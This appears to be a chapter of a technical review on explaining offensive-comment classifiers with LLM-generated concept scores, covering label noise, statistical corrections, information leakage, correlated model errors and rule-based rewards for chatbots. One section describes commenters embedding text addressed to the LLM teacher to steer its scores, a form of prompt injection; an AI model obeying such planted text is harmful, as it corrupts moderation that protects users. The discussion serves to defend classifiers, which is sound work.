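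In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, to write out a probability for every label, then compared these probabilities with the votes of human annotators. One dataset contains 3,575 news sentences, with five votes on whether each is factual, opinionated or mixed. When a model gave "factual" or "opinion" a higher probability, more annotators had generally chosen that label too, but this pattern did not appear for "mixed". For all three models, rounding the probabilities to a single label moved them further from the human votes, both on this dataset and on a collection of hate speech. So the models' uncertainty partly matches human disagreement, which is a reason to keep soft scores even when the teacher is sometimes wrong.

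### A judgement about the wrong text

SCBM's Reddit dataset pairs each comment with the one it answers, and the prompt includes both. In one pair, the first writer makes a crude sexual taunt and the second replies with a slur about the first writer's intelligence. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues found "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" among the top ten adjectives for the reply. Both adjectives describe the taunt, although the prompt asked only about the reply.

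The dataset labels the reply "hate speech", so a classifier can reach the right verdict partly for a wrong reason, and an accuracy test wouldn't reveal this. The same mistake matters more when somebody objects to a sexist comment, because the objection may also get a high score for "sexist". Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues point out that a teacher's sensitivity to context could be useful for judging whole conversations.

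For single comments, a developer could score the first comment separately and give the classifier both sets of scores. If the teacher always adds 0.4 of the first comment's "sexist" score to the reply's, the classifier can learn to subtract that amount, as it did with the dialect error. This doubles the number of questions and works only as far as the spillover is consistent.

### Drawing conclusions from the weights

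The weights of a logistic regression correctly describe the classifier however bad the scores are, because they show how each score changes the total. They can still be misleading about the comments. The weight of −1.2 for "colloquial" only cancels the teacher's error, but a reader could take it to mean that colloquial comments are less offensive.

Even random errors can mislead a reader when there are several concepts. Suppose that only "insulting" affects the label, with a true weight of 1, but that "sarcastic" comments are often insulting too, so the two concepts have a correlation of r. The teacher scores "sarcastic" perfectly and "insulting" with random errors of variance v, on a scale where the true scores have a variance of 1. A linear regression then gives, on average,

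weight of "insulting" = (1 − r²) / (1 + v − r²)

weight of "sarcastic" = r × v / (1 + v − r²)

With r = 0.5 and v = 1, the weights are 0.43 for insults and 0.29 for sarcasm. Sarcasm appears to matter two thirds as much as insults, although it has no effect of its own. More training texts make the estimates of these weights more precise but don't correct the error.

If the developer knows how large the random errors are, an older method called regression calibration can reverse the shrinkage. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes that the method works fully in linear models with enough data but only approximately in other models, including logistic regression. The approximation gets worse as the errors grow.

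### When the choice of model decides the finding

Baumann and colleagues measured how often an LLM's errors change a study's conclusion. They examined regressions in which the LLM's label is the outcome, whereas in a concept classifier the LLM's answers are the inputs. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, first with human labels and then with the LLMs' labels, using five to seven prompts per task. One hypothesis, for example, is that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and others compare male and female authors.

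They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. In the table, a false difference is one that appeared only in the LLM's labels. The other two columns cover comparisons in which the human labels showed a statistically significant difference.

| Source of the labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
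|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random labels seldom create a difference between groups, because their errors don't depend on the group. The LLMs' labels did so more than three times as often, which suggests that their errors often differed between the groups. In some of these cases, the human labels had only just missed significance. But Baumann and colleagues also compared the LLMs with labels that had the same F1 and purely random errors, and the LLMs led to more wrong conclusions on several tasks.

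These results suggest that political judgements need particular care. The share of wrong conclusions was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but above 65% for some models on tasks about ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of issues. The results don't show which authors or parties the models treat unfairly.

High label accuracy gave little protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The level of agreement between human annotators on a task didn't predict this risk.

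For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, a dishonest researcher could find a model and prompt that produced a false one, and they could reverse 68% of the real differences. Even with only the seven best models, they could produce a false difference for 70%. The style of the prompt explained almost nothing in the analysis of what predicts errors, because no style is much better than the others on average. But each rewording changes some labels, and a few changed labels can push a borderline result either way.

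A developer who tries several teacher models and reports only the weights that make the best story has the same problem. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before looking at the results, and reporting every combination tried.

### Correcting a total with a few human labels

The simplest conclusion is a count, such as the share of comments that are dehumanising. A fairly accurate teacher can get this badly wrong if the concept is rare. Suppose the true share is 1%, and the teacher says "yes" to 90% of the dehumanising comments and to 2% of the others. It reports

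0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%

which is nearly three times too many. With known error rates, a developer can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The 90% here is the recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) covers this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, for content that breaks a platform's rules. The formula gives a wrong estimate if the error rates were measured on examples chosen for convenience and the teacher judges the platform's most viewed content less accurately than those examples. For a rare concept, people also have to check many negative cases to estimate a small false positive rate precisely.

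Two newer methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, correct a regression without assuming anything about the teacher's errors. People label a random sample of the texts, and the differences between their labels and the teacher's correct the rest. Let gᵢ be the prediction for text i, yᵢ the human label and πᵢ the probability of drawing the text for the sample. Rᵢ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The corrected label is

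ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − gᵢ)

Suppose people label one comment in 20, so π is 0.05, and the teacher gives a score of 0.8 to a comment that isn't insulting. If the comment is not in the sample, its corrected label is 0.8. If it is, the corrected label is 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. Neither number makes sense by itself, but the average over possible samples is right:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−15.2) = 0

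The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels. The method can correct a conclusion about thousands of comments, but it can't show whether a moderator should remove a particular one.

In the basic form of prediction-powered inference, gᵢ is the teacher's score. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposed design-based supervised learning, which first trains another model to predict the human label from the teacher's score and other facts about the text. Each text's prediction comes from a model that didn't see that text's label.

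The guarantee holds only if the researcher knows the probability of drawing each text and no text has a probability of zero. All the texts must be available when the researcher draws the sample, so the correction doesn't extend to next year's comments. The human labels must also be right, because if the annotators misread dialect B, the corrected result will contain the same error.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals computed from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common each label was in 17 real datasets, using an older model, Flan-UL2, as the teacher. On misinformation, the model labelled about 78% of texts correctly, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3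 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so adding the model's labels made almost no difference.

Wang and Li compared both corrections on three datasets. People labelled 100 news sentences (five people per sentence), 300 comments and 450 protest reports. The table gives the typical error of the regression weights, in percentage points, when the teacher's scores are Qwen3-32B's probabilities.

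| Dataset | Human labels alone | Uncorrected scores | Prediction-powered inference | Design-based supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news sentences | 12.35 | 16.80 | 9.82 | 11.30 |
| Hate speech in comments | 5.23 | 3.84 | 5.62 | 4.78 |
| Types of protest | 5.19 | 4.06 | 4.53 | 4.30 |

Design-based supervised learning beat human labels alone for every model and dataset. Prediction-powered inference did worse than human labels alone on hate speech, with both Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna. This can happen when the differences between the teacher's labels and the human labels vary more than the human labels do.

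The uncorrected scores did best on the hate speech and protest datasets and worst on the third. Their bias was small on the first two, and they avoid the chance variation of a small human sample. But a researcher can't tell whether the bias is small on a given dataset without some human labels, and adding more labels reduces error only in the corrected scores.

Soft scores also beat hard answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset after either correction, but in only five without correction. This is probably because soft scores contain more information but can be badly calibrated, and the correction removes the resulting bias.

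Baumann and colleagues found such corrections less useful. The methods they tested greatly reduced false differences, but made missed differences up to 60 percentage points more common than mixing human and LLM labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average. Baumann and colleagues used older models and hard labels, and counted changes in significance instead of measuring the size of errors, which may explain much of the contrast with Wang and Li's results.

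### Correcting the weights of a concept classifier

Egami and colleagues' method applies when the LLM supplies the outcome. In a concept classifier, people supply the outcome and the doubtful numbers are the inputs. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator called Predict-Then-Debias. It requires people to score the concepts for a random sample of texts, and it combines three regressions:

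corrected weights = teacher's scores, large set + (human scores, sample − teacher's scores, sample)

Suppose the teacher's scores for 20,000 comments give "insulting" a weight of 2.0. On another 1,000 comments, the teacher's scores give 2.2 and human scores give 3.1. The corrected weight is 2.0 + (3.1 − 2.2) = 2.9. The weight from human scores alone would be right on average, but with only 1,000 comments it could be far off by chance. If those comments happen to contain unusually offensive insults, both 2.2 and 3.1 are probably too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error.

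The result is valid no matter how poor the teacher is, provided the samples are large enough. An adjusted version, which multiplies the teacher's weights by factors estimated from the data, gives confidence intervals no wider than those from the human scores alone. The intervals come from repeating the whole calculation on random resamples of the data.

Kluger and colleagues tested the estimator on house prices, using night-time lighting and road density that a computer had estimated from satellite images. Regressions that treated these estimates as correct consistently overstated the effect of lighting. When correct measurements were available for 1,500 of the 40,000 places, the corrected weight was about right on average and varied less than a weight calculated from those 1,500 places alone.

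The human work grows with the number of concepts. Scoring 1,000 comments on ten concepts takes 10,000 judgements, while scoring them on SCBM's adjectives would take more than 200,000.

The corrected weights show how the real concepts relate to the label, so they belong in a report about what makes comments offensive. The live classifier still receives the teacher's scores, so it needs different weights that compensate for the teacher's errors.

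### A second model as a check

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to check one LLM with another. This works less well the more often both models are wrong about the same texts.

| Share of each model's errors that the other repeats | Comments on which they agree | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (independent errors) | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 85% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 15% |

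As the models share more errors, they agree more often and their agreement means less.

There is good evidence that models share errors, although it comes from multiple-choice questions and CV ratings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often choose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using a more accurate second model doesn't necessarily make its errors more independent of the first model's.

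*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. On a yes-or-no concept question, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

A second model is still useful for finding errors, since at least one model must be wrong when they disagree. A developer can have people review the comments on which the models disagree. But if both models misread dialect B in the same way, they will agree, and this check will miss their errors. A student is an even weaker check on its teacher, because it is trained to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including the wrong ones.

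Some statistical methods use several imperfect labels in place of human ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more labels from different models or people to correct regressions with a yes-or-no input. The classic form of this idea assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. Three LLMs trained on much the same internet text may violate that assumption, and a mistake that all three make will be treated as correct. Averaging over several models and prompts has the same weakness, which is one reason to keep a sample of human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, or about 430 to 850 of the 8,541 German comments.

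### Comments that try to influence the teacher

Commenters can also cause errors on purpose, because their comments are part of the teacher's prompt. They may learn by trial and error which phrasings get low scores, or include text addressed to the teacher to steer its answers. Asking about each concept separately offers limited protection, because the same comment appears in every prompt. In the first worked example, a comment that got the best possible score on all three concepts would have a total of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08, whatever it said.

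Text that addresses the model affects a student less than its teacher, because a small encoder doesn't follow instructions. Unusual wording can still mislead the student, and if its training data included comments that address the model, it learned from the teacher's false scores for them.

Authors copy tricks that get comments past the classifier, so error rates from last year's sample may no longer hold. A platform has to keep drawing new random samples for people to label. These must include comments the classifier let through, because an author whose trick worked has no reason to appeal.

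## Whether a concept score measures what its name says

A moderator can check every step from a score of 0.82 for "insulting" to the verdict "offensive", but not how the LLM produced the score, because nobody can follow a computation that uses billions of parameters. The score may reflect how insulting the comment is, but it may also reflect the LLM's general impression that the comment is hateful.

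Suppose careful readers find two comments equally insulting, but the teacher gives one an insult score of 0.9 and the other 0.7 because only the first seems hateful overall. If the classifier gives the insult score a weight of 2, the first comment's total is 0.4 higher as a result. The classifier's verdict may well be right, but its explanation wrongly attributes that 0.4 to insults.

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name implies. Leakage makes explanations less faithful, meaning they are less true to what produced the prediction. Unlike an ordinary scoring error, leakage also tends to make the classifier more accurate, so accuracy tests don't reveal it.

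### How extra information gets into a score

Training the concepts and the label together can cause a concept score to measure something other than what its name says. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They built models that could pass only one of the ten clinical concepts to the final step, and compared their predictions with those made from that concept's true value. The first column of figures shows the errors averaged over the ten concepts.

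| How the model learned | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and grade together (joint) | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Concepts first, then the grade from predicted concepts (sequential) | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Concepts and grade separately (independent) | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values, no prediction needed | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than was possible using that concept's true value. The single concept score must therefore have carried extra information about the arthritis grade. The sequential models also did slightly better than was possible using the true values, which suggests that their scores leaked some of this information too, but less of it.

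Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage doesn't require joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to judge whether each remaining digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. The correct answer to both questions was no for every digit, so correct outputs would have left the second network at 50% accuracy, but it reached 69%.

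This happened because the first network gave slightly different probabilities to digits of different shapes. The same effect let Hinton and colleagues' student network recognise 3s without being trained on any. This detail makes soft scores useful for distillation, but it also lets them carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same leakage with randomly defined concepts, and it grew as they added more of them.

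### What a frozen teacher prevents

SCBM leaves the LLM's parameters unchanged, so training on the final labels cannot alter the concept scores, which rules out the kind of leakage that joint training causes. But if the LLM judges a comment to be offensive, it may be more likely to answer "yes" to any unflattering adjective. Psychologists call this bias the halo effect when it occurs in human raters.

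Such an effect could be too small to notice in any one score and still decide the verdict. Suppose the teacher adds 0.02 to every hostile adjective when it considers a comment offensive, while each score varies between comments with a standard deviation of 0.2 for unrelated reasons. If half the comments get the extra 0.02, a single score identifies them with only 52% accuracy. Averaging k independent scores reduces the unrelated variation by a factor of √k, so accuracy becomes

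Φ(0.05 × √k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 adjectives, that is 76%. Real scores are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but a long list still amplifies a weak leak.

Some concepts nearly restate the label. SCBM's list contains "hateful", which Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues found to be among the most relevant adjectives for the label "hate speech" in one version of their Reddit classifier.

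Experiments on images show that a concept score can measure the class label instead of the concept if the label influences the concept annotations. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined a method that assigns each concept to certain bird species and marks it only on photographs of those species. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the classifier still nearly matched an ordinary network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction, because learning a concept marked only on one species is almost the same as learning the species. Accuracy dropped when they annotated all the images for every concept. CB-LLM's correction carries a similar risk for text, since it sets a concept's score to zero when the concept belongs to the wrong label.

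Human annotations can have the same flaw. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard bird dataset assigns concepts by species. A bird photographed from behind may therefore have the label "striped breast", which a model can predict only by recognising the species.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model describes each image in words, a program deletes class and group names, and a text classifier predicts the class from what remains. The researchers call this design leakage-free by construction, and it does stop the classifier from influencing the captions or reading the class name in them. But if the captioning model recognises a species, it may describe that species' typical markings even when they aren't visible. Removing "hateful" from SCBM's list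 would have the same limitation.

### A formal measure

A score for "insulting" should help predict offensiveness, because insults are offensive. To find leakage, a researcher has to ask what the score adds once the true concept values are known. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

leakage = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | true concepts and scores)

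H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. It is estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then averaging −log₂ p over the test examples for each classifier, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If the first classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and the second always gives it 0.8, the leakage is the difference, 0.51 − 0.32 = 0.19 bits.

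Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much hidden information the scores carried. Their estimates generally fell as they reduced that information. A few estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, so the estimates can be unreliable, particularly with little data.

The leakage measure requires human judgements of the concepts, which SCBM's datasets lack. Those judgements should also be graded rather than yes-or-no. If people only mark comments as insulting or not, a score that correctly separates vicious insults from mild ones will be counted as leaking, because that distinction helps predict the label. It would be fairer to have several people read each comment and compare the score with the share who call it insulting.

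A low leakage value doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates leakage as the extra information predicted concepts carry about the label, compared with true concepts. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's value was low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore explain little about the prediction.

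### Soft scores can hide more than hard answers

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a soft score can carry much more. Soft scores are more repeatable, but they keep small differences that a classifier could exploit and that yes-or-no answers mostly discard.

In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed a bottleneck whose classifier receives only hard concept predictions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to limit the information that reaches the classifier. Hard concepts usually reduce accuracy, so Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel that passes extra information directly to the classifier. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the side channel recovers some accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

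Hard yes-or-no answers don't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. SCBM has more than 200 adjectives, so hard answers would still allow an enormous number of combinations.

Comparing soft scores with hard answers can still be informative. In the hospital study by McInerney and colleagues, soft scores predicted death better than hard answers did. This could be because the soft scores captured useful uncertainty about the diagnoses, or because they reflected a general impression of how ill the patient was. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap in predictive performance as a sign that the concept list may lack relevant concepts or that experts should split some concepts into more specific ones.

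### What SCBM's evidence shows

In Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' shuffling test, "insulting" stood out on GermEval, where shuffling its score lowered macro-F1 by 0.037, so the classifier clearly uses that score. But the test can't show why the score is useful. If it were really the teacher's guess about the label "offensive", shuffling it would also lower macro-F1, perhaps more than shuffling any other adjective. The small effects elsewhere are also ambiguous. They could arise because the list has many near-synonyms, or because a general impression of offensiveness is spread across all 200 scores and shuffling one leaves it intact in the other 199.

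Fifteen colleagues of the researchers, none of them involved in the project, rated SCBM's adjectives. Each rater saw eight counter speech replies, two from each of four types, along with the hateful comment each reply answered. For each reply, they rated the five adjectives that SCBM ranked as most relevant.

| Type of reply | Relevant | Possibly relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 62.0% | 25.3% | 12.7% |
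| Denouncing | 51.3% | 36.7% | 12.0% |
| Humour | 30.0% | 27.3% | 42.7% |
| Question | 24.7% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| All 600 ratings | 42% | 30% | 28% |

The results suggest that many of the explanations look sensible to readers, at least for factual and denouncing replies. But the questionnaire apparently included no randomly chosen adjectives for comparison, so it is hard to say how good SCBM's 42% is. It would be impressive if colleagues had called 5% of random adjectives relevant, but poor if they had called 35% relevant.

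The colleagues also saw the predicted type of each reply, which may have encouraged them to accept adjectives that suit the type rather than the text. The questionnaire had only three versions, so the ratings cover at most 24 different replies. Most importantly, the study measured whether adjectives fit the text, and an adjective can fit even if its score had no effect on the prediction or reflected something else.

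### More revealing tests

Irrelevant adjectives such as "wooden" can serve as controls. De Santis and colleagues found that the number of concepts matters in such a test. When every image was annotated for every concept, real concepts beat random words if about three to five concepts explained each prediction, but random words did about as well with ten or more. SCBM should therefore be tested with short concept lists as well as its full one. Random adjectives would also provide the missing baseline for a user study.

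If people have scored the concepts for a sample of comments, the developer can compare their scores with the teacher's separately for offensive and inoffensive comments. A teacher that scores insults by guessing whether a comment is offensive could match people well across the whole sample, because offensive comments often contain insults, but the guess would do little to help it match them among comments with the same label.

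Editing a comment so that only one concept changes gives more direct evidence of what a score measures. For example, an editor could change "Everyone who moved here from that town is an idiot" to "Everyone who moved here from that town is a commuter". The score for "insulting" should fall, while the score for "generalising" should stay near 0.74. If the "generalising" score drops to 0.40, much of the original score depended on the insult. People should judge the edited comments too, because some concepts are hard to separate. Calling one person an idiot may actually be less insulting than calling everyone who moved from a town an idiot.

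Another test is to correct the teacher's scores by hand, which should improve predictions in a faithful system. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applied this test to image classifiers. Replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones raised accuracy for three designs but sharply lowered it for the label-free model. That model also stayed almost as accurate after the researchers shuffled its concept labels, although the accuracy of a classifier that depends on the concepts' meaning should have fallen to chance. These results strongly suggest that the label-free model's predictions relied on information outside the named concepts.

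With an LLM teacher, a drop after correction may also mean that the classifier's weights were compensating for badly calibrated scores. To separate the two causes, the developer can refit the classifier on human scores for some comments and test it on others. If the refitted classifier does well, the problem was mainly calibration. If it still does much worse than the original, either the original relied on leaked information or the human scores are too noisy to be useful.

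### When the list leaves something out

Leakage is especially likely when a model's concepts are not enough to predict the label. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive if at least two were true. The true values of two concepts give an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the third sometimes decides the label. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts reached 0.999, because its two scores also encoded information about the third.

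A list is complete if the text tells a classifier nothing more about the label once the true concepts are known. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to build such a list automatically. Their method, CT-CBM, starts with an ordinary text classifier. A small language model tags the training texts with topics, and a program groups these into candidate concepts and adds them one at a time. Meanwhile, a residual connection predicts the label directly from the classifier's internal vector. Its importance for a text is

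|residual contribution| / (|residual contribution| + Σ |concept contributions|)

The program stops adding concepts when the average importance stops falling, then removes the residual connection. These are the percentages of correct predictions with BERT as the underlying classifier:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | CT-CBM | Number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0 | 90.6 | 11 |
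| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.3 | 10 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 57.5 | 13 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 90.6 | 11 |

Ten to thirteen concepts were enough to nearly match the ordinary classifier on three datasets. The loss of five points on medical abstracts shows that the stopping rule doesn't guarantee a complete set of concepts.

The concepts may also not match their names. The F1 for detecting concepts was only about 0.51 to 0.63, measured against the small language model's tags. It is surprising that nearly all the labels are correct if the concepts behind them are often wrong. Bhan and colleagues trained the concepts and labels jointly, which can cause leakage, but they did not measure the leakage. In one news classifier, a concept called "Financial terms related to money" helped predict "Science and Technology", and the word "internet" was important for activating it, so the concept may detect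 technology companies instead.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues built a version of SCBM that also reads the text through a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base encoder, which gives indirect evidence of how much the scores miss. Average macro-F1 rose only from 0.685 to 0.696. It fell slightly on three datasets but rose from 0.630 to 0.714 on the seven types of counter speech, where the adjectives clearly miss something. The researchers conclude that the scores capture most of the useful information. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the scores measure what the adjectives mean, because scores that leak a lot of information beyond those meanings would also leave little for the encoder to add.

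De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from a trained image classifier instead of guessing them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the classifier's internal numbers as a large set of units, few of which are active for any one image. GPT-4.1 names each unit after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't, then labels up to 1,000 images by whether they show the concept. A new concept layer learns from those labels. The table compares the percentage of correct predictions when five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of each decision.

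| Images | Original classifier | Its own concepts | Label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7 | 73.7 | 58.1 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4 | 72.8 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

Using the classifier's own concepts clearly helps when explanations have to be short, but it doesn't show whether the concepts' names are accurate. The researchers treat each name as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended.

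Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is acceptable, even desirable. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals omits scales, a strict bottleneck may fail to recognise reptiles, while a leaky one can still recognise them. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leakage need not make corrections to concept scores useless, provided that training also rewards accurate predictions when all the concepts have their true values.

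This argument is good when people want accurate predictions that they can sometimes correct, but weaker when someone has to justify a decision. A moderator who tells a user that a comment was removed for being insulting needs the score to measure insults. It would be more honest to report the residual information as a separate contribution labelled "other" than to hide it inside "insulting", although this would leave part of the verdict unexplained.

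### Do concepts help people decide?

Even faithful concepts are of limited use if they don't help people make better decisions. Bogani and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether they help. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support, chosen at random. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and predicted the right label for eight of each person's ten items.

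| Support from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Birds: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people were more accurate with concepts than with no support. Compared with showing the predicted label alone, concepts improved accuracy by only two to four percentage points, and none of these overall differences was statistically significant. The benefit was clearest for emails the model misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This suggests that the concepts helped some people notice the model's mistakes.

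People mostly changed concepts that were wrong. On the bird photographs, they changed 33% of the incorrect concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of photographs correctly when they had changed a concept and 79% when they had not. On emails, they changed 22% of the incorrect concepts and 9% of the correct ones, with no gain in accuracy. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without these people, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. Those who remained may simply have been more motivated, although excluding people who never changed a concept made no difference on emails.

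People who changed concepts rated the model lower on one of eight trust questions, which asked whether it could do better than a novice. Their overall trust did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. Some loss of trust could be healthy if people had just seen the model make mistakes.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is "condescending", so SCBM's adjectives are more like the email concepts than the stripes on a sparrow's chest. SCBM also has more than 200 concepts instead of six, so a moderation tool would have to choose which ones to show. If leakage is spread thinly across all the concepts, correcting the few visible scores would leave most of the leakage in place.

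## Concept scores in training and monitoring AI systems

An LLM can score a chatbot's reply on whether it contains an apology, just as it can score a forum comment on whether it is insulting. Developers use such concept scores to filter what AI systems do and to train them.

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot by giving each of its replies a number, called the reward, and adjusting the chatbot to make replies with high rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, an LLM that has learned from human comparisons which of two replies people prefer. The reward model returns a single number without explanation, so several groups have tried to replace or supplement it with concept scores.

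### Predicting which reply people prefer

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had an LLM rate replies from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as whether a reply is factually correct or gives enough detail. The reply's length was a fourteenth input. A logistic regression then predicted which of two replies people would prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = sigmoid(Σⱼ λⱼ × (A's score on feature j − B's score on feature j))

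The weighted sum of a reply's scores can then serve as its reward. The researchers fitted the weights to human comparisons from two datasets, one of conversations with AI assistants and one of answers on Reddit. To test the reward, they had a small model write 16 replies to each question and picked the reply with the highest reward. Claude 2 then compared the picked reply with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the picked reply.

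| How the reply was picked | Assistant conversations | Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features rated by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

Most of the advantage on conversations came from using an LLM's ratings at all. When Flan-T5-XL rated only "helpfulness", the picked reply won 70.7% of the time. Using six features gave the best result, 75.4%, but the margins of error are about three points. An ordinary reward model trained on much more data reached 82.9%.

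The weights depended on which LLM rated the features. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with Flan-T5's, although the human comparisons were the same. Many of the features overlap, which makes such reversals more likely. With GPT-3.5's ratings, the largest weight was on "helpfulness", which is nearly the same as asking which reply is better.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a system that identifies the most informative concept labels to collect, so it needs fewer labels to learn the concepts.

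### Turning written rules into a reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used concept scores to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. They started from a written policy under which, for example, a reply to a request for criminal advice should apologise briefly, say that it can't help, and not lecture the user. They broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions, including "contains judgmental language" and "provides a complete and accurate response".

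An LLM scores each proposition from its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", much as in SCBM, except that the prompts include worked examples. The program also combines the propositions into five classes of reply, from "ideal" to "disallowed". It multiplies the probabilities that a class requires, then rescales the results across classes. Depending on the type of request, this gives 18 to 23 inputs φⱼ, and the chatbot's reward is

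reward = ordinary reward model's score + Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ

Fitting the weights took no human comparisons. For each of about 6,700 requests, a model wrote four replies of deliberately different quality, and the written rules ranked them. Training then minimised the average over pairs of

max(0, 1 + reward of worse reply − reward of better reply)

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to improve the wording of the questions.

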